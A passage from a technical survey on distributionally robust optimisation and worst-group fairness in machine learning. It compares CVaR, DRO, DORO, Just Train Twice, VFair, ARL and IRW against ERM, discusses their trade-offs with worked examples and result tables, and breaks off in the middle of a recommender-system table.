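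Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, shows that collapse into ERM affects many criteria besides CVaR and DRO. With zero-one loss, a classifier with the lowest error rate also minimises every quantile of the loss and the tilted loss. Criteria that aren't monotone can do worse than collapse into ERM. For example, the variance of the zero-one loss is e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, so it is zero for a classifier that is always wrong as well as for one that is always right.

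### Training on a smoother loss

Developers rarely train on zero-one loss because it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods can't minimize it. They use a surrogate such as the hinge or logistic loss, which can take many values, so the argument above no longer applies directly. For this case, Hu and colleagues prove the weaker result that any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which puts more emphasis on samples with high losses.

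With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, tilting the logistic loss at t = 1 changes no decisions. The logistic loss at margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the tilted loss at t = 1 is the logarithm of the mean of exp(ℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on sample i. Since exp(ℓᵢ) = 1 + exp(−mᵢ), minimising the tilted logistic loss is the same as minimising the average exponential loss, as AdaBoost does. Under these conditions, ERM with either the logistic or the exponential loss assigns every case to its more likely class.

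With a restricted model, the decisions can differ, but not necessarily for the better. Holland constructs a case with only two candidate classifiers. In one version, the first classifier is right on 90 per cent of the data with a margin of 2 and wrong on the other 10 per cent with a margin of −4. The second reverses all the scores, so it is wrong on 90 per cent. The first has a logistic loss of 0.13 on each sample in the 90 per cent and 4.02 on each of the rest, while the second has losses of 2.13 and 0.02. ERM picks the first. Minimising the largest loss picks the second, and so does CVaR for any τ below about 0.19.

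Holland proves that the tilted loss can't avoid the collapse for very flexible models, because with the usual surrogate losses, any model that minimises the tilted loss also has the lowest error rate. The proof doesn't cover CVaR, which is unaffected by changes in losses below its threshold. Flooding and SoftAD, which are not monotone, can avoid the collapse. Flooding lowers the average training loss to a chosen level θ and raises it whenever it falls below θ. SoftAD does something similar for each sample separately. In theory, though, if a perfect classifier exists, there is a θ for which none of either method's optimal models has the lowest error rate.

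Holland also trained neural networks on four image datasets, choosing each method's setting by its accuracy on validation data. All the methods reached practically the same test accuracy. For the tilted loss, this selection gave t = 0, which is ERM, in every run. One would expect this from the results on zero-one loss, since selecting by accuracy can undo the training objective's intended effect.

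DRO did worse in tests by Hu and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL ball around the training samples. It had a higher error rate than ERM on all eight. When they computed the worst error rate under changes in class proportions, DRO did better than ERM on two datasets, equally well on one and worse on five. A version that reweights whole classes instead of single samples did better than ERM on seven and practically as well on the eighth, though usually with somewhat lower ordinary accuracy. Treating each sample as its own group makes the objective useless in this respect, because a single sample is either right or wrong. The collapse doesn't affect the version that reweights classes, because a class can have any error rate between 0 and 1.

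### Choosing a classifier at random

*Boosted CVaR Classification* gets expected losses between 0 and 1 without groups by picking a classifier at random for each sample. Suppose five classifiers each get 10 per cent of the samples wrong, and no two make a mistake on the same sample. Half of the samples then have exactly one classifier that gets them wrong, so their expected loss is 0.2, and the other half have an expected loss of zero. At τ = 0.1, the CVaR of these expected losses is 0.2, compared with 1 for any one of the five classifiers used alone.

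Randomising a classifier never makes its CVaR worse at a given average error rate e. A sample's expected zero-one loss can't exceed 1, and the tail's total loss can't exceed the total over all samples, so CVaR is at most min(1, e/τ), which is the value for any deterministic classifier.

Zhai and colleagues trained a series of classifiers with a variant of AdaBoost, then used validation data to choose the probability of picking each one so that CVaR was as low as possible. If the learner can always keep its weighted error rate below some level g, the training CVaR can get as close to g as desired. With 50,000 samples, guaranteeing a CVaR within 0.1 of g takes at least 500 classifiers. In practice, they trained 50 or 100, and improvement slowed after about 30.

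On COMPAS, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and two datasets of small images, the ensembles had much lower CVaR than ERM when τ was small. When τ was large, the algorithm put nearly all the probability on the first classifier, the ERM one. The ensembles improved the tail by giving up accuracy on the samples that ERM handles well, as the paper acknowledges.

It also depends on averaging over the classifiers before computing CVaR. Whichever of the five classifiers the system picks, 10 per cent of the samples still get a wrong answer, and the CVaR of the actual errors is still 1. The lottery changes who bears the errors, which may be fairer than having the same people always lose, but it doesn't reduce the number of people harmed on a given day.

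Random decisions also encourage people to keep trying until they get the result they want. Zhai and colleagues give the example of someone who repeatedly applies for a credit card, and they leave the problem open. An applicant whom only one of the five classifiers would accept has an 89 per cent chance of at least one acceptance in ten attempts.

### When the model fits every training sample

Any aggregator gives the same value to two models that have zero loss on every training sample, even if their losses on new cases are very different. Large neural networks often come close to zero loss on every training sample.

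*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied the problem in group DRO, which needs group labels in training. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show water birds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up less than 1 per cent of the training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction.

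With standard training, the networks correctly classified at least 99 per cent of the training samples in every group. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented such a close fit by either penalizing large parameters much more strongly or stopping training early. The table shows test accuracy in the worst group.

| Dataset and training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
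| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation alone made ERM perform worse on the worst group in both image datasets. The choice of objective matters only when a model can't fit all the training data, because ERM then fits the rare group poorly. Group DRO's average test accuracy was never more than 3 percentage points below ERM's. However, a stronger regularisation penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

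Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement under standard training, but it was 17 points better than ERM on Waterbirds. A model can have perfect accuracy without zero loss, and how training gets there can still matter.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) examines when reweighting samples during training stops affecting the result. Its theory covers any method that repeatedly reweights the training samples and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss, including DRO with group or per-sample weights.

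Suppose a linear model has three coefficients, all starting at zero, and two training samples. The first sample has features (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and the second has features (0, 1, 0) and target 2. With squared loss, a gradient step on either sample changes only the coefficient of its nonzero feature. The sample weights affect how fast the first two coefficients move, but training ends at (1, 2, 0) whatever the weights are. The third coefficient stays at zero, even if it would matter for new cases.

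The general proof has the same structure. With squared loss, every gradient step is a combination of the samples' feature vectors. If there are n samples and their feature vectors are linearly independent, such steps can reach only one point that fits all n samples, so ERM and every reweighting method that reaches zero training loss end up there. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to wide neural networks, whose predictions become arbitrarily close to ERM's as the width grows. They also trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1, using ERM, fixed weights and group DRO. All three runs converged to the same coefficients.

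For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the coefficients grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one that maximises the smallest margin, again regardless of the weights. This result requires that no sample's weight shrinks to zero. CVaR may not meet this condition, because it gives zero weight to every sample outside the tail. The result for squared loss does cover CVaR, provided the training loss reaches zero.

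Mild regularisation doesn't help. If a wide network trained with squared loss and a penalty on parameter changes still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from ERM's by at most a multiple of √ε. The penalty has to be strong enough to keep the model from fitting the training data closely, which agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' findings. The theory assumes very wide networks and very long training, so it doesn't rule out gains from stopping early. But Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which these methods did not clearly beat ERM on real applications even with early stopping.

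They suggest adding data or starting from a better pretrained model, since the samples and the starting point determine where training ends. Another option is to change the loss. With an exponential loss, multiplying a sample's weight by 10 has the same effect as lowering its margin by ln 10 ≈ 2.3, a difference that becomes negligible as the margins grow. If the loss instead falls as 1/mᵃ, where m is the margin, the same change in weight is equivalent to dividing the margin by the a-th root of 10. This factor stays the same as the margins grow, so the weights still influence the final classifier.

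A third reply is to demand larger margins for smaller groups. Sagawa and colleagues do something similar by adding C/√n_g to the training loss of a group with n_g samples, because small groups tend to have larger gaps between training and test performance. In one Waterbirds model, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. This correction has no counterpart for single samples, because if every group has one member, the added term is the same for all groups and changes nothing.

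### Wrong labels attract weight

Suppose model P has a loss of 0.1 on eight of ten samples and 1.1 on the other two, while model Q has a loss of 0.4 on all ten. If the two high-loss samples are mislabeled, choosing Q fits two wrong labels better but raises the loss on the eight correctly labeled samples from 0.1 to 0.4. Minimizing CVaR selects Q for any τ below 2/3. If the two samples are instead real patients with unusual symptoms, Q may well be the better model.

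In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) argue that this problem explains much of DRO's poor performance in practice. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 records from the COMPAS data. CVaR and χ² DRO had lower accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training even though their training loss fell steadily. The researchers then trained with ERM and removed the 200 samples with the highest losses, doing this five times in all. On the remaining 4,049 records, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels made them unstable again but hardly affected ERM. *Contextures* (2025) gives the same diagnosis.

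The label-flipping test is good evidence that wrong labels harm DRO. The removal test is harder to interpret. Reoffending is difficult to predict, and the paper's models were wrong about roughly 30 per cent of people, so many of the 1,000 removed records may have accurately described people who behaved unexpectedly.

At each training step, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO) drops the share ε of samples in the batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. It finds the CVaR or χ² threshold for the remaining samples, then updates the model. A dropped sample can count again later if its loss falls.

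With ε = 0.2, DORO drops both of P's hard samples, and P's CVaR is 0.1 at every τ. With ε = 0.1, it drops only one of them. P's CVaR over the other nine samples is then 0.1 + 1/(9τ) when τ is at least 1/9, so Q still has the lower CVaR for τ below 0.37. The choice between the models therefore depends on a guess about how many labels are wrong.

Zhai and colleagues prove that the guess ε needn't be exact, as long as it is at least the true share of outliers. If the mean squared loss on clean data is bounded, the best DORO model's CVaR on clean data exceeds the minimum by at most a multiple of √ε. For χ² DRO, they need a bound on a higher moment of the loss. If the fourth moment is bounded, the excess is of order ε^¼, so halving it requires reducing ε sixteenfold. No method can improve on these orders in the worst case.

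They also bound the worst group's risk by the larger of three times the CVaR version of the DORO loss and 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/τ, where σ² bounds the mean squared loss and τ is the smallest group's share. With τ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the second term is about 1.5, so the bound is uninformative for losses between 0 and 1, which can never exceed 1.

The main experiments used COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not. The table shows mean test accuracy in the worst group.

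| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| χ² DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| χ² DRO with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO improved the worst group's accuracy in all six comparisons, though some of the gains are well within the margin of error. Zhai and colleagues say it also improved average accuracy in every case, but for χ² DRO on CelebA the average fell from 83.9 to 82.2 per cent. ERM averaged 95 per cent there, so the worst group's gain came with a large loss of average accuracy, with or without DORO.

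The algorithm doesn't use group labels, but the researchers used them to choose τ, ε and which checkpoint to keep. When they tried to choose models without labels, for example by the lowest CVaR or the lowest DORO loss, no strategy worked well. The table therefore shows how well DORO can do when the groups in the validation data are known.

Dropping the highest losses can also remove the people the method is meant to protect. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8 per cent of the data, so a filter that drops the highest 1 per cent of losses (ε = 0.01) could in principle discard all of it. Worst-group accuracy in CelebA rose with ε, peaked at 0.005, and then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that 0.005 is close to the true share of outliers, but it might equally be the point where the filter begins to remove too many members of the rare groups.

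### Outlier-robust methods after DORO

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a DORO-style filter to a smoother form of DRO that weighs many possible distributions instead of using only the worst one. The paper proves that the combined procedure converges, provided the filter removes the outliers' influence as the sample grows.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that DORO's guarantees apply to the model that exactly minimises the DORO loss, but nobody has shown that the algorithm gets near that model. They also criticise an outlier-robust form of Wasserstein DRO, showing that as its radius shrinks to zero, it becomes a variant of CVaR that discards the samples with the lowest losses and keeps the outliers.

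Their own method treats errors in the training data and later changes in the population as separate problems. It assumes an adversary can inspect the clean training samples and replace a share ε of them with anything. The model must do well on every population within a given Wasserstein distance of the clean one. For linear models with suitable losses, such as the hinge, logistic or absolute loss, the worst average loss over these populations equals the average loss on the clean one plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Each training step needs an average of the feature vectors, each multiplied by a bounded number that depends on the loss. The algorithm computes this average with an estimator that a small share of extreme vectors can't move far. Its final error is of order √ε and doesn't grow with the number of features, although the required number of samples does.

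This is a stronger result than DORO's because it covers an algorithm people can run, but it solves a different problem. The penalty depends only on the coefficients, so the objective gives no additional weight to samples with high losses. If P and Q are linear models with equally large coefficients, the objective chooses P however uneven P's losses are. Li and colleagues chose Wasserstein DRO partly because CVaR and related objectives amplify outliers, which their method avoids by not controlling the tail of the losses.

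Someone who wants both has to separate errors from hard cases using information other than the loss. For example, a clinic could recheck the diagnoses of the two patients on whom P does badly. DRO makes this easier by showing which records to check first.

### Making well-served people worse off

A penalty on unevenness can also fall because the model gets worse for people with low losses, even if it gets better for no one. In moral philosophy this is the levelling-down objection, a name from Derek Parfit's work in the 1990s. If equality is valuable in itself, then making the better-off worse off is an improvement in at least one respect even when it helps no one, which many people find absurd.

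The objection applies directly to minimising the standard deviation, either alone or added to the mean with too large a weight. The usual reply is to require a monotone aggregator, such as CVaR, the χ² ball or the tilted loss.

However, monotonicity rules out only the case where no sample gains. It doesn't limit how much the well-served samples may lose for a small gain elsewhere. For P, the tilted loss at t = 1 gives each hard sample e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of an easy one, so for small changes it allows up to about 2.7 units of extra loss on the easy samples for each unit taken off a hard one. At t = 3, the rate is about 20. CVaR at τ = 0.2 has no such limit. It would allow the losses of all eight easy samples to rise from 0.1 to almost 1.1 to bring the other two down from 1.1 to 1.09. This is open to much the same complaint as levelling down, though it isn't strictly levelling down because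 two samples benefit.

A cap on the average loss, as in the method of Wang and colleagues, limits the total damage. If the cap equals the lowest achievable average, it also rules out levelling down, since any model that is worse for some samples and better for none would exceed it. A looser cap still allows levelling down. With a cap of 0.4, a model could raise P's eight low losses from 0.1 to 0.225 and leave the two high ones at 1.1. The standard deviation would fall from 0.4 to 0.35, and nobody would be better off. A monotone aggregator would score the new losses as no better than the old ones, so the cap works best when combined with one.

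Both replies concern training losses, and a higher training loss doesn't always mean that anyone is worse off. Flooding and SoftAD raise training losses that have fallen too low. In Holland's experiments, models trained with them generally had a lower average loss on test images than models trained with CVaR, DRO or the tilted loss, with about the same accuracy. The levelling-down objection applies to a model's losses on new cases, where a higher loss means a worse prediction for someone.

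## Comparisons with methods that know the groups

Sample-level objectives are most attractive when nobody has recorded group labels. Comparing such an objective with ERM and with a method that uses the labels, usually group DRO, is one way to estimate how much accuracy is lost without them. If the worst group's accuracy is 60 per cent under ERM, 70 per cent under CVaR and 80 per cent under group DRO, CVaR has achieved half of group DRO's gain over ERM. In published experiments, this share ranges from almost zero to more than 100 per cent. The best results for images and text also depend on a smaller set of group labels, which the researchers used to choose settings such as τ.

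### Toxic comments

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) compared methods on CivilComments in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*. They represented each comment by the words in it and trained linear classifiers, so that the methods differed mainly in their objectives. They evaluated the classifiers on 16 overlapping groups, each combining one of eight identities that a comment may mention (such as female, Muslim or Black) with a label, toxic or non-toxic. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over 20 runs.

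| Method | Group labels in training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | no | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| χ² DRO | no | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | yes | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| LV-Group | yes | 82.8% | 51.6% |

CVaR and χ² DRO each recovered about half of group DRO's gain. But Chen and colleagues chose each method's degree of robustness by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, so both had some help from group labels. The chosen settings were also extreme. CVaR used τ = 0.05, and the χ² ball was large enough for the adversary to put all the weight on two comments in each batch.

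ERM's 2.2 per cent suggests that the model labelled almost every comment non-toxic. If so, part of the other methods' gain could come from giving toxic comments more weight, which requires no identity labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) note in *Just Train Twice* that balancing the two labels did about as well as group DRO for the worst group on this dataset.

Chen and colleagues' method, LV-Group, controls both group and individual losses. It removes comments with unusual features, then adds a smooth maximum of the individual losses (the tilted loss at t = 10) to the group DRO loss. Without that term, group DRO on the filtered comments reached only 45.3 per cent accuracy in the worst group, so the improvement came from the term. When Chen and colleagues added it to the average loss instead, worst-group accuracy was 18.5 per cent. Here, controlling individual losses helped when combined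 with group labels but could not replace them.

### Just Train Twice

The best-known attempt to do without group labels in training is Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021. It relies on the fact that a network with limited training tends to learn easy correlations and misclassify the samples that break them, such as the water birds on land in Waterbirds. The method has two stages:

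1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data), then list the training samples it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model with ERM on data in which each listed sample appears λ times and every other sample once.

The limit on the first stage matters because a fully trained network could get every training sample right, which would leave the list empty. With λ = 1, the method reduces to ERM.

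JTT trains its final model to minimise a weighted average of the losses, with weights fixed in advance. It is therefore not an aggregator of the final model's loss vector, and the earlier bounds on group risk don't apply to it.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets where a misleading feature correlates with the label. Each group is a combination of that feature and the label, such as water birds on land or blond men. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

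| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

JTT recovered 75 per cent of group DRO's gain, averaged over the four datasets. By the same calculation, CVaR recovered about 21 per cent, ranging from 1 per cent on MultiNLI to 41 per cent on CelebA. The CivilComments result may overstate how close JTT comes to group DRO, because Liu and colleagues trained group DRO on only four groups there, defined by the label and whether a comment mentions any of the identities. Group DRO needs groups that don't overlap, which is why they used so few.

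JTT can also fall well short of group DRO. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 60.4 per cent for JTT and 74.5 per cent for group DRO. JTT's average accuracy was also lower.

### Why a high loss is an imperfect marker

Liu and colleagues checked what JTT's list contains against the group labels, which the method doesn't use. The worst group here is the one where ERM had the lowest test accuracy.

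| Dataset | Worst group's share of the data | Share of the worst group on the list | Worst group's share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

The list includes most of the worst group, but at least four in five of its entries belong to other groups. Judging from the figures, it contains about 5.5 per cent of the training samples in Waterbirds and 30 per cent in MultiNLI.

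Some of the other entries are on the list because their label is rare. Water birds on water fit the misleading correlation, yet their share of the list is 2.4 times their share of the training data, probably because only 23 per cent of the images show water birds. Blonde women are overrepresented on the CelebA list for the same reason. Samples with wrong labels can also have high losses (see the previous section).

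These extra entries aren't necessarily harmful. When Liu and colleagues removed the water birds on water from the list, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.7 per cent. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86 per cent. So in this experiment, the list's mix of groups mattered much more than which images were on it. A high loss was useful mainly as a clue to an image's group rather than as evidence that the particular image needed more weight.

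CVaR follows the losses more closely than JTT does, but performs worse. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got the best validation results with τ = 0.2. With that setting, the worst group's share of the tail varied between 1 and 10 per cent during training, and at times the tail contained only a fifth of the group. On CelebA, the best τ was 0.0085, about the size of the worst group. The tail had a slightly higher proportion of blond men than JTT's list, but it was so small that it contained only 13 per cent of them. On MultiNLI, the best τ was 0.5, and the worst group gradually dropped out of the tail. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, the best τ was far larger than the worst group's share of the data, so the earlier bound on group risk doesn't cover that group.

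A possible explanation is that CVaR keeps changing which samples it emphasises. Liu and colleagues tested this by updating JTT's list during the final training on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6 per cent with an update every 50 epochs and 86.8 per cent with one every 30, but only 72.1 per cent with one every 20 and 77.1 per cent with one every 10. This supports keeping the list fixed, at least on Waterbirds, although Liu and colleagues have no theory of why it helps.

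### Group labels in the validation data

For all their results so far, Liu and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also tried choosing settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table shows how this changed worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
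|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels for tuning, JTT did about as well as ordinary ERM, which had worst-group accuracies of 60.0 and 41.1 per cent in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. The ERM figures come from a different study, but the comparison suggests that nearly all of JTT's advantage depended on the validation labels. Tuning for average accuracy typically selected weaker regularisation and longer training, which lets a network fit its training data so closely that the sample weights stop mattering.

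JTT can work with only a few group labels, however. With labels for a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), it still reached 86.9 per cent, but with a twentieth it fell to 76.0 per cent. On CelebA, it reached 82.2 per cent with a twentieth of the validation set (993 images). JTT is therefore a good option for someone who can label a hundred or a thousand samples but not the whole training set, provided they know which groups to label.

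*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still tunes JTT on worst-group validation accuracy. It also describes GEORGE, which needs no group labels at any stage. GEORGE trains a network with ERM, clusters the samples by the network's learned features, and runs group DRO on the clusters. It then keeps the version of the model with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster. GEORGE helps the real groups only as far as the clusters resemble them.

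### VFair: even losses under a ceiling

Wang and colleagues choose their model without group labels. Their method, VFair, is the one described earlier, which minimises the standard deviation s of the losses under a ceiling on the average loss m. Finding every model below the ceiling would be expensive, so each training step instead moves the parameters in the direction opposite to

λ∇m + ∇s,

where ∇ denotes the gradient. The method recalculates λ at every step as the larger of

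1 − (∇m · ∇s)/‖∇m‖² and m/s.

The gradient expression ensures that, for small steps, the average loss falls at least as fast as under ERM. It raises λ when reducing the standard deviation would increase the average. The ratio m/s prevents negative weights, since the combined step gives sample i the weight λ + (ℓᵢ − m)/s.

If λ = m/s, that weight is ℓᵢ/s. For model P (a loss of 0.1 on eight samples and 1.1 on two), each hard sample then has 11 times the weight of an easy one. A step with weights proportional to the losses also lowers the mean squared loss, which is a monotone objective when losses are non-negative. VFair therefore avoids raising low losses just to match the high ones.

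If the average loss is convex and has a unique minimum, training with small enough steps eventually produces the same model as ERM, unless it stops early. Wang and colleagues keep the model from the epoch whose average loss is closest to that of a fully trained ERM model.

The regression experiments used four datasets, with ten runs on each. Law School and COMPAS have outcomes of 0 or 1, which the models predict as numbers, and their groups combine sex and race. Communities and Crime has 16 groups. AgeDB, a set of face photographs with ages, has two groups, defined by gender. All figures in the table are multiplied by 100.

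| Data | Average squared error, ERM → VFair | Worst group's error, ERM → VFair | Variance of the errors, ERM → VFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 12.88 → 12.95 | 19.75 → 19.08 | 4.89 → 3.66 |
| COMPAS | 23.08 → 23.15 | 24.49 → 23.83 | 3.23 → 0.47 |
| Communities and Crime | 41.15 → 41.17 | 109.72 → 106.40 | 87.52 → 67.44 |
| AgeDB | 4.25 → 3.57 | 4.32 → 3.63 | 0.57 → 0.23 |

The variance fell by between 23 and 85 per cent, but the worst group's error fell by only about 3 per cent on the first three datasets. On AgeDB, the worst group's error and the average error both fell by 16 per cent. So most of the reduction in unevenness was within the groups. On COMPAS, VFair also came close to the uniform model, which would score 25 with no variance.

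VFair also did better than two regression methods that use the sensitive attributes in training. Both had higher average error than ERM on all three datasets where Wang and colleagues tested them, and about twice ERM's error on Communities and Crime. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that these baselines are weak than that group labels are of little use.

In classification, the loss variance fell by 71 to 88 per cent on Adult, Law School, COMPAS and CelebA, but the worst group's accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant on the first three. A binary classifier is correct on a sample when its logistic loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69. VFair moves high and low losses closer to this threshold, but a group's accuracy changes only if some of its losses cross it. Wang and colleagues conclude that regression can be made fairer without group information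 or a higher average error, but that classification may need group information.

### Weights that depend on a person's record

CVaR lets an adversary choose each sample's weight separately, while group DRO gives all members of a group the same weight. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), proposed by Preethi Lahoti and colleagues in 2020, falls between the two. Its adversary is a second, simple model that computes the weights from the data recorded for each sample. The adversary learns to give high weights where the main model does badly, and the main model learns to reduce the weighted loss.

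Suppose P's two hard samples are the only loan applicants over 70. A simple rule based on age can raise both weights together. But if one of the hard samples instead has a high loss because of a typing error and otherwise looks like the easy samples, a simple rule can't single it out. This makes ARL less sensitive to isolated errors than CVaR. ARL also doesn't need an estimate of the smallest group's size, but it can miss a group if membership can't be inferred from the data or the adversary is too simple to describe the group.

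In the tests by Wang and colleagues, ARL performed almost the same as ERM, with worst-group accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of ERM's on all four classification datasets. This may be partly because they selected the epoch by its closeness to ERM's loss, which discourages solutions that give up average performance to help a group.

### Weighting samples by their influence

Raising a sample's weight doesn't necessarily help other people the model serves badly. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes Intrinsic ReWeighting (IRW), which weights each sample by how much training on it would help the worst-off. IRW has no group labels, so the worst-off are the τ share of samples with the highest losses, as in CVaR.

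Let F be the average loss in this tail. A small training step on sample i changes F in proportion to −∇F · ∇ℓᵢ. IRW calculates

vᵢ = ∇F · ∇ℓᵢ,

replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

Suppose a model has one parameter and three samples in the tail, whose losses have slopes of 2, 2 and −1. The slope of F is their average, 1. The two samples whose slopes have the same sign as F's get values of 2 each, and the third gets zero despite its high loss. An easy sample outside the tail with a slope of 0.5 gets 0.5. After rescaling, the weights are 0.44, 0.44, 0 and 0.11. IRW can thus ignore a hard sample whose slope is opposite in sign to the tail's average and still learn from easy samples whose slopes match it in sign.

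IRW trains without individual group labels, but it needs τ, which Li and colleagues set to the smallest group's share of the data. They suggest estimating this share by randomised response. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant flips again and lets the second flip decide the answer. If a share β of people say they belong to the group, the true share is about 2β − ½. The estimate is noisy for small groups. Law School's smallest group makes up 2.7 per cent of the data, and the standard error is 2.8 percentage points with 1,000 participants and 0.3 points with 100,000.

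The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Li and colleagues. Minimax Pareto fairness (MMPF) uses the group labels in training. The groups combine gender with race, except in CelebA, where they combine gender with whether the person looks young.

| Method | Adult | Law School | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
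| ERM | 80.2% (84.7%) | 74.5% (85.6%) | 63.2% (66.7%) | 89.8% (92.8%) |
| ARL | 80.1% (84.6%) | 74.8% (85.3%) | 63.3% (66.7%) | 89.8% (93.3%) |
| VFair | 80.4% (84.7%) | 75.3% (85.4%) | 63.9% (66.8%) | 91.1% (93.4%) |
| CVaR | 69.9% (75.1%) | 57.1% (75.0%) | 48.8% (53.4%) | 64.8% (69.0%) |
| IRW | 79.8% (84.4%) | 77.4% (87.2%) | 64.6% (66.3%) | 91.1% (92.4%) |
| MMPF | 81.2% (85.3%) | 78.7% (88.3%) | 63.9% (66.4%) | 91.6% (92.9%) |

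IRW comes close to MMPF and is slightly better on COMPAS. This is not strong evidence that group labels are unnecessary, because MMPF is only about 1 to 4 points above ERM, which Li and colleagues left out of their table. Other methods therefore have little improvement to match, and on Adult, IRW is slightly below ERM. The two papers share several authors and use the same datasets, but their set-ups may differ, so small differences between the upper and lower rows mean little.

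CVaR does far worse than ERM. Setting τ to the smallest group's share of the data satisfies the condition for the bound on group risk, but on Adult, Law School and COMPAS it makes the tail smaller than the share of people that even a good classifier gets wrong. This is the small-tail problem again, and average accuracy on COMPAS falls almost to chance. Adult didn't need such a small tail, because the group with the lowest accuracy made up about 63 per cent of the data, while the smallest group made up 4.8 per cent.

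A variant of IRW also uses the gradients to find outliers, removing samples whose gradients resemble few others before it computes the weights. On COMPAS, its average accuracy of 66.9 per cent was slightly higher than IRW's, but its worst-group accuracy of 63.9 per cent was slightly lower. IRW is slow even without this step because it computes a separate gradient for each sample. An epoch on CelebA takes 3.5 minutes, compared with 1.4 for CVaR.

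### Recommending the next item

CVaR did much better in a study of recommender systems. In *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict which item a user will view next. Their main dataset, Retailrocket, contains the browsing histories of 22,178 users of an online shop. They grouped users by the popularity of the items they viewed (niche, diverse or popular) and by the length of their history (short, medium or long).

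The measure is NDCG@20, which is 1 if the user's actual next item is ranked first, 0.63 if it is second, and 0 if it isn't in the top 20. Acharya and colleagues chose τ and the group methods' step size by overall NDCG on validation data, so CVaR was trained and tuned without group labels.

In one test, each user belonged to only one popularity group, and the three groups had equal shares of the training data. CVaR scored 0.225 for niche users, 0.228 for diverse users and 0.256 for popular ones. Group DRO scored 0.215, 0.213 and 0.248, and ERM 0.214, 0.210 and 0.240. The next table shows the more realistic case, where every user belongs to one group of each kind. Group DRO can handle only one kind at a time, so the researchers trained it separately on each. Streaming DRO is a version of Group DRO that smooths the group losses across batches.

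| Method | Niche | Diverse | Popular | Short | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.212 | 0.208 | 0.238 | 0.186 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.223 |
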